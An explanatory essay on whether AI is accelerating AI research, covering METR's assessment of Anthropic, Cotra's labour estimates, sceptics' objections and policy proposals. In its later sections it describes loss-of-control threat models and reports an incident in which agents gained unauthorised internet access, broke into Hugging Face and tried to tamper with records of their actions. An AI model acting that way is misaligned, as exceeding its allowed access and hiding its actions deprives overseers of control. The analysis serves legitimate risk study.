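### From more code to more research

Kwa (2026) estimates how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. Thomas Kwa works at Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The simplest version of his model splits a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as planning, thinking and writing. If coding used to take a fraction β of the researcher's time, and AI multiplies code output by M while everything else stays the same, total output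 rises by a factor of M^β. With β at one half and M at 8, total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The formula's result depends little on how well extra code can stand in for other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 over the plausible range. If code is a poor substitute, extra code is worth less and researchers would turn to other things. They would still produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster (about 23 times, in one of Kwa's cases), which would free a lot of time for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, each extra line is worth more, but a much smaller gain in coding speed would explain the eightfold rise.

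The inputs matter more. If researchers used to spend 30 per cent of their time coding, eight times the code gives a factor of 1.9, and if they spent 70 per cent it gives 4.3. AI may also write more lines for the same job. By a rough estimate from an earlier METR trial, developers with AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task. Kwa corrects for that, assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and gets a range of about 1.8 to 2.1. His central estimate is 2.5, from coding agents alone.

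Surveys of researchers produce higher figures, such as the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and having technical staff who had no AI but did every kind of work four times as fast. It concludes that so large a gain was very unlikely.

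In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. This is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed, and METR (2026) cites the 40-point error as a warning about its own later survey of AI use. Models have improved greatly since then, but the trial has become hard to repeat. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part in a new version because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably made AI look less useful than it was.

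In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, and criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

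### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Later in the year, METR measured more directly how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The data covered unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try them.

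The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses all the scores to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can place two models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain.

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

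When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make the comparison with Anthropic's own earlier models the better one. Which explanation is right matters a great deal, because 1.4 is a modest acceleration and 1.9 is close to a doubling.

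METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, and that other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on the compute bottleneck, but outsiders can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the details.

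METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and key intermediate measures, so outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that it saw a stronger case than it could publish. Perhaps it did, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff did not all agree.

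Bot Mutiny lists two further limits. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

### A jump or a new trend

Even if the scores are right, a single jump can account for a year of faster progress. From Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview brought one large jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz was sceptical of this argument but thinks it was a valid position. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made the argument much harder to defend.

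*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos still fits the data well if the line after it is also about 1.6 times as steep as the line before. On that reading, some of the year's progress came from an advance that may not repeat, and the continuing acceleration is smaller than METR's headline figure.

An earlier essay, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, raised the possibility that Mythos Preview used more training compute than the trend implied. In that case, the jump would be temporary, and later models would fall back towards the old pace. METR's compute data count against this explanation, but a one-time gain could also have come from another source, such as a new training method.

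The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before. The research group Epoch AI dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its own index to April 2024, roughly when companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that these models brought a one-off jump and improved two to three times as fast as other models. AI was doing little of the research at the time, so a doubling doesn't prove that a feedback loop has started. That depends on what caused the doubling, which is the part of METR's assessment with the least public evidence. However, METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the new acceleration comes on top of the one from reasoning models.

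### What the public heard in August

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to register further improvement. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and, according to Brinsa, added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator.

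The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at twice the company's fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. By the time Anthropic filed to go public, it was warning investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

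### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has already been crossed and that a doubling matters much more than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Starting from METR's estimate, she argues in three steps that AI must be making human researchers far more than twice as fast, perhaps ten times as fast.

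1. Better software and more training compute both raise a model's capabilities. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in all. Doubling the total makes four. Training compute still supplies only one of them, so software has to supply three, which is three times its old rate. If software had contributed two thirds of past progress, it would need to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for doubt about how large the speed-up is, and how much of it is due to AI, by using a range of two to three.
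2. Software progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combine in the simplest standard way, so research effort is the square root of labour times compute. If compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. That gives four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Holding the new pace takes more and more labour, so after several months the figure must be higher than at the start. Cotra settles on roughly ten.

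The first two steps magnify any error in the starting figure. The table applies these steps to METR's range of estimates, assuming that software and training compute previously contributed equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Software progress | Labour needed, if labour and compute matter equally | Labour needed, if labour has a weight of 0.7 |
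| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 4.8 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 | 9.4 |

The all-developer estimate of 1.4 implies a roughly threefold speed-up in labour, close to what Kwa inferred from code. The speed-up is smaller still if AI caused only 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Step 2 fails altogether if labour and compute are poor substitutes. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, so no amount of AI labour could have tripled software progress. Conversely, if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, compute can't have limited research as tightly as it does in that example.

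Step 3 depends on how long AI has been driving the acceleration. Suppose, in the growth model of the previous section, that total research effort to date used to triple every year. Doubling the pace of software progress then takes twice the usual effort at first, about 3.5 times after six months and six times after a year. Squaring those gives 4, 12 and 36 times the labour. Cotra's figure of ten is reasonable if AI became the main cause around the spring of 2026. The full-year figure of 36 is far above anything Anthropic's staff have reported, which fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. If ideas did not get harder to find, step 3 would add nothing and the range would stay at four to nine.

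Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models. The match is encouraging, but self-reports of this kind have misled METR before. Kwa calculates a lower figure for the same doubling. Using a weight of 0.55 for labour, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested, he finds that doubling the overall speed of research and development takes about 3.5 times the labour. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from Cotra's first and third steps, which Kwa leaves out.

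By tenfold, Cotra means that research goes as fast as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside. That is a larger speedup than giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way. If the gains keep feeding back into research, she writes, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But METR measured only one change of pace, which can't show whether another will follow. The extrapolation assumes that the gains compound, and that requires the returns to research to hold up.

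### How the sceptics' objections have fared

Ramez Naam questioned the intelligence explosion in September 2026, arguing that AI could handle only short tasks, that costs were rising, and that no acceleration was visible. Another sceptic, El Louadi, had objected in December 2025 that no self-improving AI system existed.

Naam's point about acceleration was defensible on the public data of the time. METR's assessment, published two months later, largely rebuts it for one company's benchmark scores. Evidence of acceleration outside the benchmarks is weaker. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate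 rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, without either company's growth having to speed up.

The objection about short tasks is somewhat weaker given Claude's 76 per cent success rate on Anthropic's least clearly specified coding problems. A version of it still holds, because METR's estimate covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Much of research is not like that, such as deciding which question is worth asking or noticing that an experiment measured the wrong thing. METR's understanding was that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

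The new data do least to settle the objection about rising costs. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but AI systems that do research also run on chips, and a company that spends heavily on them owes at least part of its speed to that spending. If costs grow faster than the benefits, the loop will stall when money or chips run short. OpenAI's hundredfold rise is as consistent with this objection as with the optimistic view.

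El Louadi's objection still holds if self-improvement means a system that builds its successor without people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, reserves the term recursive self-improvement for that fully automated case. It describes AI agents that write code, run experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. But progress can accelerate before full automation, as METR argued in criticizing Anthropic's February report. Premise 2 requires only that an explosion could come soon. That is considerably easier to believe now than when El Louadi wrote, because one company's progress has roughly doubled in pace, probably with AI as the main cause, although nobody has yet observed AI building its successor without people.

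### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The primer's division of labour suggests that the most useful thing to watch is who chooses the research questions and interprets the results. If people keep doing both, they will eventually become the bottleneck as coding gets faster and experiments get cheaper. If AI systems take over those decisions and progress speeds up again, the sceptical reading becomes hard to defend. According to the primer, the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. A share like Anthropic's 26 per cent would be more informative if the company reported these decisions separately from the rest of the work.

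The capability index could settle the argument about a jump fairly quickly. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year, AECI gains around seven points a quarter, compared with about four at the old rate. A return to four would suggest a one-off advance, a steady seven would mean a lasting but constant speed-up, and a further increase in the rate would be the first direct sign of compounding. But models are nearing the top scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, and a model can't show much improvement on a test it has nearly mastered. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming more difficult for METR too. A flattening line could therefore mean that progress has slowed or that the tests have become too easy, and METR would need harder tests to know which.

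Companies already hold other useful data. Kwa suggests measuring how researchers now divide their time. If they have moved away from coding as it became faster, the rest of their work is holding them back, and if they code more than before, the extra code is probably valuable. The spending figures that Cunningham and colleagues asked for would test Naam's point about costs. The dates when most employees first get access to each new model would help establish the generation time that Ord wants companies to report. METR had those dates for Anthropic, including for models the company never released. Public launch dates are a poor substitute, because employees may have used a model for months to help build the next one before it is released.

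## Whether fast progress is what makes AI dangerous

Premise 3 of the priority claim holds that speed is what makes the outcome dangerous. Chan and 21 co-authors made a detailed case for this in September 2026. The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026). Chan and colleagues describe three routes from an intelligence explosion to catastrophe: society fails to adapt in time, people lose control of AI systems, or a small lead over rivals becomes a decisive one. Speed matters much more in some of these routes than in others.

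### Speed compared with what

If everything in the world sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point this out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and conclude that the trouble comes from uneven acceleration. Technology speeds up, but people still think, talk and learn at their old pace, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. They compare this to living through all the technological change of the past century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

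They also imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he and his colleagues would probably have taken a different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. A more routine example is that the US medicines regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. This may be because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, a rule that would still apply if AI designed a vaccine overnight.

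MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that faster progress would give people less time to understand important decisions before making them, and would take away the chance to learn by slow trial and error. They do not claim that it would be worse overall; it would also bring cures and wealth sooner.

### When threats outrun defences

An intelligence explosion would bring forward dangerous abilities, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. Governments and companies would have less time to agree to slow or forgo a technology, and less time to build defences. AI can also speed up some threats much more than the defences against them. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while a vaccine needs factories, distribution and people to inject it. In computer security, attack and defence are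 both largely digital and could keep pace with each other, though organisations may still be slow to install fixes.

The step most open to doubt is from cleverer AI to new abilities in the physical world. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that was generally more capable than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. Anthropic has expressed a similar doubt: "More intelligence can't learn what a drug does over decades of use." Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists rapid transformation of the world as a separate claim from self-improvement and superintelligence, and a person could accept the other two while doubting it.

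MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. They estimate this would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas becoming harder to find. In their conservative scenario, AI multiplies research effort by ten million. They expect the need for physical experiments to slow progress, but not enough to prevent a century's worth in a decade. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance rapidly while particle physicists waited for new machines. AI systems could also spend the equivalent of millions of years working out which experiments would be most informative.

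Most of the apparent safety margin between 600 and ten million comes from the choice of formula. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different one, in which extra researchers run out of tasks they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must happen in sequence. The same ten-millionfold increase then raises technological growth from about 1.5 per cent a year to just under 20 per cent, while fitting a century of progress into a decade needs about 15 per cent. They concede that the case is no longer clear at that point, even before adding back the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

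Physical bottlenecks are therefore a serious objection to the forecast of a century of progress in a decade. They are a weaker objection to the worry that defences will fall behind threats, because the delays that slow new technology also slow vaccines, probably more than they slow viruses. Cyber attacks and manipulation don't need factories, so if AI accelerated only what happens on computers, much of the danger would still arrive quickly, while medicine would advance relatively little.

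Large-scale physical power would probably take longer to build up and be easier to see coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion" in which AI and robots replace nearly all skilled labour, so that factories can build more factories without waiting for workers. But people would have to help build the first capable robots, and they compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person", so they expect a fairly gradual start.

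Experts have very different ideas of where recursive self-improvement would lead. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes how a working group at an AI safety event that October tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to stopping the new AI from launching probes and colonising most of the universe. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, which hacks and proves theorems but stays mostly on computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow, or AI whose actions nobody can understand. Better computer security is a sensible preparation for the first kind but almost useless against the last. Conitzer doubts that anyone has thought hard about which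 to expect.

### When people can no longer check the work

The argument about losing control has four steps:

1. AI systems take over most AI research. People then have fewer chances to notice faults, and gradually lose the expertise to recognise them.
2. Companies turn to AI systems to oversee other AI systems, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.
3. A system that pursues aims its developers did not intend passes those aims on to its successors, or gets out of the computers meant to contain it.
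4. More capable systems spread, resist removal and act against human interests. At the extreme, they marginalise humanity or drive it extinct.

Step 1 worries people partly because of how much research AI could produce for each person checking it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write). In one test of AI research skills, models used about half a million tokens on a task comparable to a researcher's working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's. At the low end of two million, if a company's 2,000 staff all did nothing but check, each would be responsible for the output of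 a thousand AI researchers.

However, most of this argument is about delegation, not speed. A company that automated its research over twenty years would also lose the expertise to notice faults, and its systems could also pass on bad aims. Speed makes the problem worse because it leaves less time for careful checking. But slowing down would help little if people eventually handed over the same decisions.

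Arvind Narayanan doubts that an explosion is close but agrees about this part of the danger. He expects that people will still be needed for work that is too hard to specify as a task, and he calls this human bottleneck good because it leaves points where people can oversee what AI is doing. Fully closing the loop could remove those points. He thinks regulating the closed loop is more important and more tractable than regulating superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. A person can hold this view without believing premise 1.

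Keeping a person in the loop may not be enough, though. Conitzer compares this to a bail hearing in which an opaque AI system labels someone "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, a researcher is unlikely to reject a superhuman system's argument that its successor is safe.

Step 2 is the most open to doubt, because AI that speeds up AI research could also speed up safety research. Chan and colleagues give this as one reason for their uncertainty, and report that AI systems have already beaten human experts on one safety research problem. If safety work accelerated as much as everything else, people might have working oversight methods by the time they needed them.

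Whether safety research would accelerate as much as capabilities research depends on how much of it needs people. Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast, but half of safety research is human judgement that cannot be sped up. Even if AI does the other half ten times as fast, safety research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast, so the speedup in capabilities research is more than five times as large. Safety results are also harder to check. Patel argued that AI does well where answers can be verified. Researchers can measure whether a training method is cheaper, but a safe system and one that merely behaves well during tests can produce the same measurement.

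Conitzer goes further and calls fully automated alignment research (research into making AI pursue the aims people intend) close to a contradiction in terms. Building the AI that will do the research is the last alignment work people do, so they have to get it right themselves. He thinks some automated process is better than none if companies start recursive self-improvement anyway, but he says relying on it would be a "Hail Mary". It seems to him that the people keenest on the approach don't feel ready either. His objection applies to handing over the whole job, not to using AI heavily while people still direct the work, which is also when the extra speed would be most useful.

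### When a small lead becomes decisive

The third route depends most directly on speed. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states can restrain one another only while none of them is vastly more capable than the rest. Chan and colleagues worry that an explosion would end this balance by turning a modest lead into an overwhelming one, for example in cyber operations. A small group with secret access to the best systems could also use them to manipulate important decision-makers.

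The faster AI progresses, the larger the advantage a given head start provides. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of another. If capability doubles once a year, the leader's systems are about 26 per cent more capable. If it doubles every month, they are sixteen times as capable. Faster progress can therefore change the balance of power even if no developer becomes more ambitious or less scrupulous.

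It is doubtful that the leader could use its advantage before others caught up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that delay held, a rival would reach the leader's present position within months, and the gap would close if progress then levelled off. Four months might be enough to disable an opponent's computer networks, but it's a very short time to build an army of robots. Chan and colleagues also note that better AI could make conflict more stable where it helps defenders more than attackers.

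Unusually, some of the harm from this route could happen even without an explosion. A government that expects an explosion to soon give its rival a decisive lead may threaten or attack first, even if it is wrong. One of the paper's longer-term concerns about power, however, hardly depends on speed. A leader who seizes power today still needs soldiers, officials and police to cooperate. If AI can do their jobs, the leader needs fewer people's consent, whether automating the state took two years or thirty.

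### What the paper asks of governments

Chan and colleagues first ask for information, most of which only the companies have. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. They would also report incidents involving systems they use internally. Independent evaluators could test systems before a company uses them for its own research. Auditors could work inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at power plants.

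Next, they ask for ways to slow or steer automated research. Governments could make further development conditional on safety measures, require companies to do the riskiest work on networks with no outside connection, or prepare to pause particular jobs in data centres. The summary by Chan and colleagues also proposes a "speed limit" on the growth of capabilities. Internationally, governments could share incident reports, run war games, and say in advance whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research. They would also need ways to verify any agreement to slow down, since no country will hold back if it suspects the others of cheating.

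The last group of measures would help society cope. It includes emergency plans, medical defences against engineered diseases, legal limits on how governments use AI, and access to AI for citizens and civil society so that they can detect and contest abuses.

The paper also says that a government could use these powers to slow every company except a favoured one, and that slower progress would delay benefits such as new medical treatments. Of the measures listed, incident reports, medical defences and limits on government use of AI would be worth having even if AI progressed at a steady pace. A speed limit and the power to pause research are much harder to justify without premise 3, and they would do the most damage if it were wrong.

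### Many hard problems at once

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think people should prepare for an intelligence explosion, but they object to treating AI takeover as the only problem that matters. They describe a common view among people who expect superintelligence, which they call "all or nothing": if alignment fails, AI permanently disempowers humanity, and if it succeeds, AI solves humanity's other problems. They argue that both claims are mistaken.

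An aligned AI system, one that does exactly what its owner wants, poses no threat of AI takeover, but an owner could more easily take over a country with its help unless laws or rival powers prevented it. Similarly, the first country to build industry beyond Earth could become so rich that it dominated the others without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse think clear international rules, agreed early, would make other countries more likely to intervene while they still could.

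MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that not all such problems can be left for superintelligent advisers to solve, because some will arrive before the advisers do and some can only be solved in advance. For example, countries are more likely to agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead. Once a country has a decisive lead, it has little reason to sign such an agreement, even with good advice from AI.

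Speed matters because the same people have to deal with every problem. If ten major problems arrive over a decade instead of a century, a government has about one year for each instead of ten, and the ministers, judges and diplomats working on one problem are not available for the next. An explosion would also supply new tools for dealing with such problems. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. They think AI will probably improve human reasoning overall, and they count missing opportunities of this kind among the challenges.

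### What follows if an explosion multiplies other risks

A popular argument for ranking the explosion first follows from this reasoning. The explosion would make every other AI risk more likely or harder to handle, including engineered pandemics, cyber attacks, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. On this view, a person who cares about any of these risks should care about the explosion more.

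Even if an explosion would multiply other risks, preventing it may not be the best way to reduce them. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of an explosion, and that one would make an AI-assisted pandemic five times as likely. If the risk without an explosion is 1, the overall risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.8. Preventing the explosion would bring it down to 1, a cut of about 44 per cent. Better vaccines and disease monitoring that halved the risk in both cases would bring it down to 0.9, a cut of 50 per cent. The possibility of an explosion also makes these measures more valuable, because they avert 0.9 units of risk instead of the 0.5 they would avert if an explosion were impossible.

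Preventing an explosion would reduce all the risks it multiplies at once. Whether prevention should be the top priority depends on whether anyone can achieve it and what doing so would sacrifice. If nobody can, the fact that an explosion multiplies other risks is a reason to work on those risks. MacAskill and Moorhouse largely recommend this, and the same reasoning underlies the coping measures that Chan and colleagues propose.

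But the argument does affect *which* work on other risks is worth doing, because only some remedies would still work if AI progress suddenly accelerated. A stockpile of protective equipment is useful whether a pandemic comes in two years or twenty. A scheme that retrains workers for new jobs over ten years fails if AI can do those jobs after one. Someone who takes the explosion seriously might therefore spend the same amount on a problem but choose a different remedy.

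### The case for a different frame

In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, says he has become increasingly sceptical that the debate about AI safety should focus on an intelligence explosion. He reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he encounters in San Francisco or on technology blogs is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion.

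Smith describes the explosion as AI becoming "godlike nearly instantaneously" once it passes a threshold. Chan and colleagues fear something much less extreme, which is years of progress happening in months. Doubts about Smith's version don't refute this more moderate one. But his objection to treating the explosion as the central concern doesn't depend on the definition, because some dangers don't require an explosion of either kind.

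Two weeks later, in *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), Smith called pathogens designed with the help of AI the most pressing issue facing humanity. The article compares the human body to software with vulnerabilities. Natural viruses and bacteria kill as a side effect of reproducing, but people could use AI to design pathogens to kill, and Smith thinks that plenty of people would be willing to try. Chan and colleagues use the same example, so both sides agree that engineered disease is dangerous. A model good enough to help design a pathogen would be dangerous even if it never helped to build another model. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that concentrating on AI that can do almost everything humans can can lead people to ignore more immediate threats that should worry sceptics too.

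The argument is older than the present systems. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, complained that sceptics dismissed AI safety by saying that an explosion sounded like science fiction. Krakovna, a machine learning researcher, thought an explosion fairly likely, but would have expected general AI to threaten human existence even if an explosion were impossible. Six reasons supported this:

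- Researchers, companies and governments gain from building AI that is as powerful as possible as soon as possible, and nothing suggests that improvement has to stop at human level.
- A sufficiently advanced system would tend to protect itself and acquire resources whatever its goal, since more computing power helps with almost any goal.
- Machines do what people ask, which may not be what they want. In one experiment, a program that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, instead built a makeshift radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers.
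- It is very hard to write common sense and ethics into code, and a system may push anything its designers left out to an extreme.
- A system could understand human values perfectly without adopting them. People understand what evolution "wanted" from their taste for sugar, and eat sweets anyway.
- A system with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers, and researchers might skip precautions that they found inconvenient.

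All six reasons would apply without an intelligence explosion. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 resembled the last of them, and it happened with the abilities AI already had. Chan and colleagues recount that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on security tests coordinated with one another, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

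The incident is good evidence that AI systems can escape their intended limits without an explosion. It is weaker evidence that they can cause a catastrophe without one, because the agents did not put themselves beyond human control. People found out what had happened, and by late September, according to Stan, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. According to premise 3, an explosion would take away this time to respond. The incident therefore supports Krakovna's view of where the danger comes from, and also Chan and colleagues' view of why speed would make it worse.

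Krakovna argued that even without an explosion there might not be enough time to stay in control, because governments and universities might not keep up with AI that reached human or superhuman level "over months or even years". Much of what people call slow progress is fast by ordinary standards. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes progress that jumps from progress that is continuous but fast, which people often confuse. Even in Paul Christiano's gradual takeoff, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it, the world economy doubles in four years, compared with about 25 today, so a legislature that takes five years to pass a law would still act too late.

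Extra time also helps only if people notice a problem and are willing to act on it. Slow progress would give regulators years to respond to visible accidents, but it might let small harms accumulate because none was alarming enough on its own. It would help much less if a system concealed a fault, or if every company could see a fault but none would fix it while its rivals pressed ahead. Those problems require better ways of inspecting AI systems and rules that bind competitors, however fast AI improves.

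## How to weigh an uncertain catastrophe against harms already happening

An intelligence explosion might never happen, but AI systems already harm people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than a thousand incidents in which they did harm or nearly did. According to premise 4 of the priority claim, an explosion could cause a loss large enough to outweigh such harms even after a discount for uncertainty. The usual way to apply the discount is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the size of a loss by its probability. A one in ten chance of losing 1,000 lives then counts the same as the certain loss of 100.

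### A worked case

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance of an explosion and, if one happens, a 10 per cent chance that it kills all 8 billion people alive. Suppose also that a programme of research and regulation would cut that risk by one hundredth.

1. The overall chance of extinction is 10 per cent of 20 per cent, or 2 per cent.
2. Two per cent of 8 billion people is 160 million expected deaths.
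3. The programme removes one hundredth of these, so it saves 1.6 million lives in expectation.

A rival programme that is certain to save 100,000 lives looks far worse. But if the chance that an explosion kills everyone is 0.1 per cent instead of 10, the first programme saves only 16,000 expected lives, and the rival saves about six times as many. The two programmes tie when that chance is about 0.6 per cent, and nobody can measure whether the real chance is above or below that. The effect of the first programme is just as hard to measure. Even at the original 10 per cent, the rival saves more expected lives if the first programme cuts the risk by less than one part in 1,600.

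### Probabilities without a track record

Insurers can estimate how often cars crash by counting past crashes, but there are no past intelligence explosions to count. Multiplying a guessed probability by the world's 8 billion people gives a figure that looks much more like a measurement than it is. A sceptic may reasonably refuse to base funding decisions on it.

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), replies that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. If you can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, you have a good reason to stay out. Reassuring estimates can also be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a million but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake. If the true risk in that case is one in ten, the overall risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the original estimate.

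The cave example is convincing partly because a person loses nothing by staying out. It gives little guidance on how much to spend on precautions, or on how many guaranteed benefits to give up.

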